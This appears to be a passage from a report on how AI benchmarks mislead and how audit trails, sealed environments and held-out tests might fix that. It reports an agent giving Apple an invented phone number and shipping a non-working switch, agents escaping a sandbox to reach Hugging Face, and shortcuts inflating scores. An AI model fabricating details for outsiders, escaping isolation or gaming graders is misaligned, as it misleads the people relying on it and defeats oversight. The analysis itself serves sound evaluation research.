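The agent needed help five times. Four cases came from Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one was the agent's fault, when it lost track of login details it had already received. A benchmark that allowed no help would have recorded a failure at Apple's two-factor login, which requires a person. If the benchmark had checked only whether the app appeared in the store, it would have recorded a success, even though the app had a sound switch that did nothing and the agent had given Apple an invented phone number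 instead of asking for a real one.

Development and submission cost $25, while checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975. Partway through, the agent unexpectedly handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

This kind of test can show that something is possible, and it can give early warning that a benchmark average rarely provides. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about automated submissions four weeks before they published. The test ranks models poorly, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. Repeating the task hundreds of times would be expensive, and the internet changes between runs. It can also be unclear how well a model did. When Anthropic had agents build a C compiler for about $20,000, admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics found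 it lacking compared with professional software.

Experts can also find a result weaker than it first appears. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 agents two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two questions are too few to establish a failure rate, and the judges may have favoured their own approach. Still, Anthropic's rating of how much research Claude leads had no comparable check by outside experts.

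Narrow training affects open-world results less because the evaluator can choose a task that no lab had reason to practise. This advantage fades if the task becomes popular, and it applies to only part of the work. In the app test, any modern agent would have been familiar with the coding but not with Apple's forms and reviewers.

### What the proposed remedies fix

The simplest reform is to publish the harness, the budget and the reasoning effort with every score. Costa writes a score as

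$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\,p,\,r,\,j) + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the model's underlying ability, $b$ the benchmark, $v$ its version, $p$ the prompts and harness, $r$ the budget, $j$ the judge and $\varepsilon$ random error. Disclosure tells readers the values of $v$, $p$, $r$ and $j$, so they can see when two scores are not comparable. It doesn't make them comparable. The Center for AI Safety described its new setup openly, and readers still can't tell how much of the rise in freelance work came from the models.

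Even a documented change of version can distort a trend. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's time horizon test and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. An improvement that doubled the old horizon would therefore multiply the new one by $2^{1.206}$, or about 2.3. The slope is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39), but someone who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of the larger increase for faster progress. The formula also has no term for whether a lab trained for the test, which can raise $Y$ without raising $\theta$ to match.

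Sealed environments stop agents from looking up answers, and a separate grader makes it harder to tamper with the result. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model works in a container without network access, and the proof checker runs in a different container. The model gets an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers instead of the web. It can still draw on whatever it remembers from training and on skills from practising similar tasks. The isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Some tasks, such as publishing an app, require internet access and can't be tested this way.

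Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with the results of a manual review of the tasks, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. The second score could matter a great deal, judging by a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that Ganhotra cites. It compared models' results on the questions most and least similar to their training data in two older coding benchmarks, and found gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent.

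He wants the same rule for labs' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1 per cent on an internal software test, up from 68.5 for GPT-5.4, but did not give rivals' results or explain how it had built or checked the tasks. An audit trail would expose faulty tasks and let outsiders recalculate a score without them, but on a private benchmark the lab would be auditing itself.

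A trail also has to include enough of the raw record. Shao and colleagues require the task's rules, the agent's actions, its submission and the grader's output before they conclude that a shortcut inflated a score. To measure the inflation, they also need a comparison run without the shortcut. Where they had one, the inflation was between 0.45 and 1.00, which would be nearly half to all of the marks on a scale from 0 to 1. They use a language model to read the records and check that each piece of evidence it cites exists. This method can't detect narrow training, which happens before the record begins. Publishing full records also gives the answers to the next model, so benchmark owners may prefer to publish a verdict on each task and show the records only to outside auditors.

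Held-out tests run by outsiders also prevent a lab from training on the exact questions or picking the most flattering settings. Labs can still train on similar questions, and outsiders can understate a model's ability, as happened with Astra under the $300 limit.

The outside testers are not entirely independent either. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Scale Labs runs the human evaluations for the Remote Labor Index while Scale AI sells training work to labs. These ties don't show that either test is biased, but they are a reason to want several testers, and there are few. In the public record that Costa assembled, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon programme.

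Testing a commercial model on a private question also makes the question less secret, because it passes through the lab's servers. Contracts can forbid the lab from keeping it, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the lab complied. It is safer to write new questions for each round, as OpenAI did with recent software flaws, and to have an outside group choose them after training has finished. The testers would then have to run older models on every new set to see whether the questions had become harder. They would also need some tasks in unfamiliar formats, or a model trained on the usual formats would keep its advantage.
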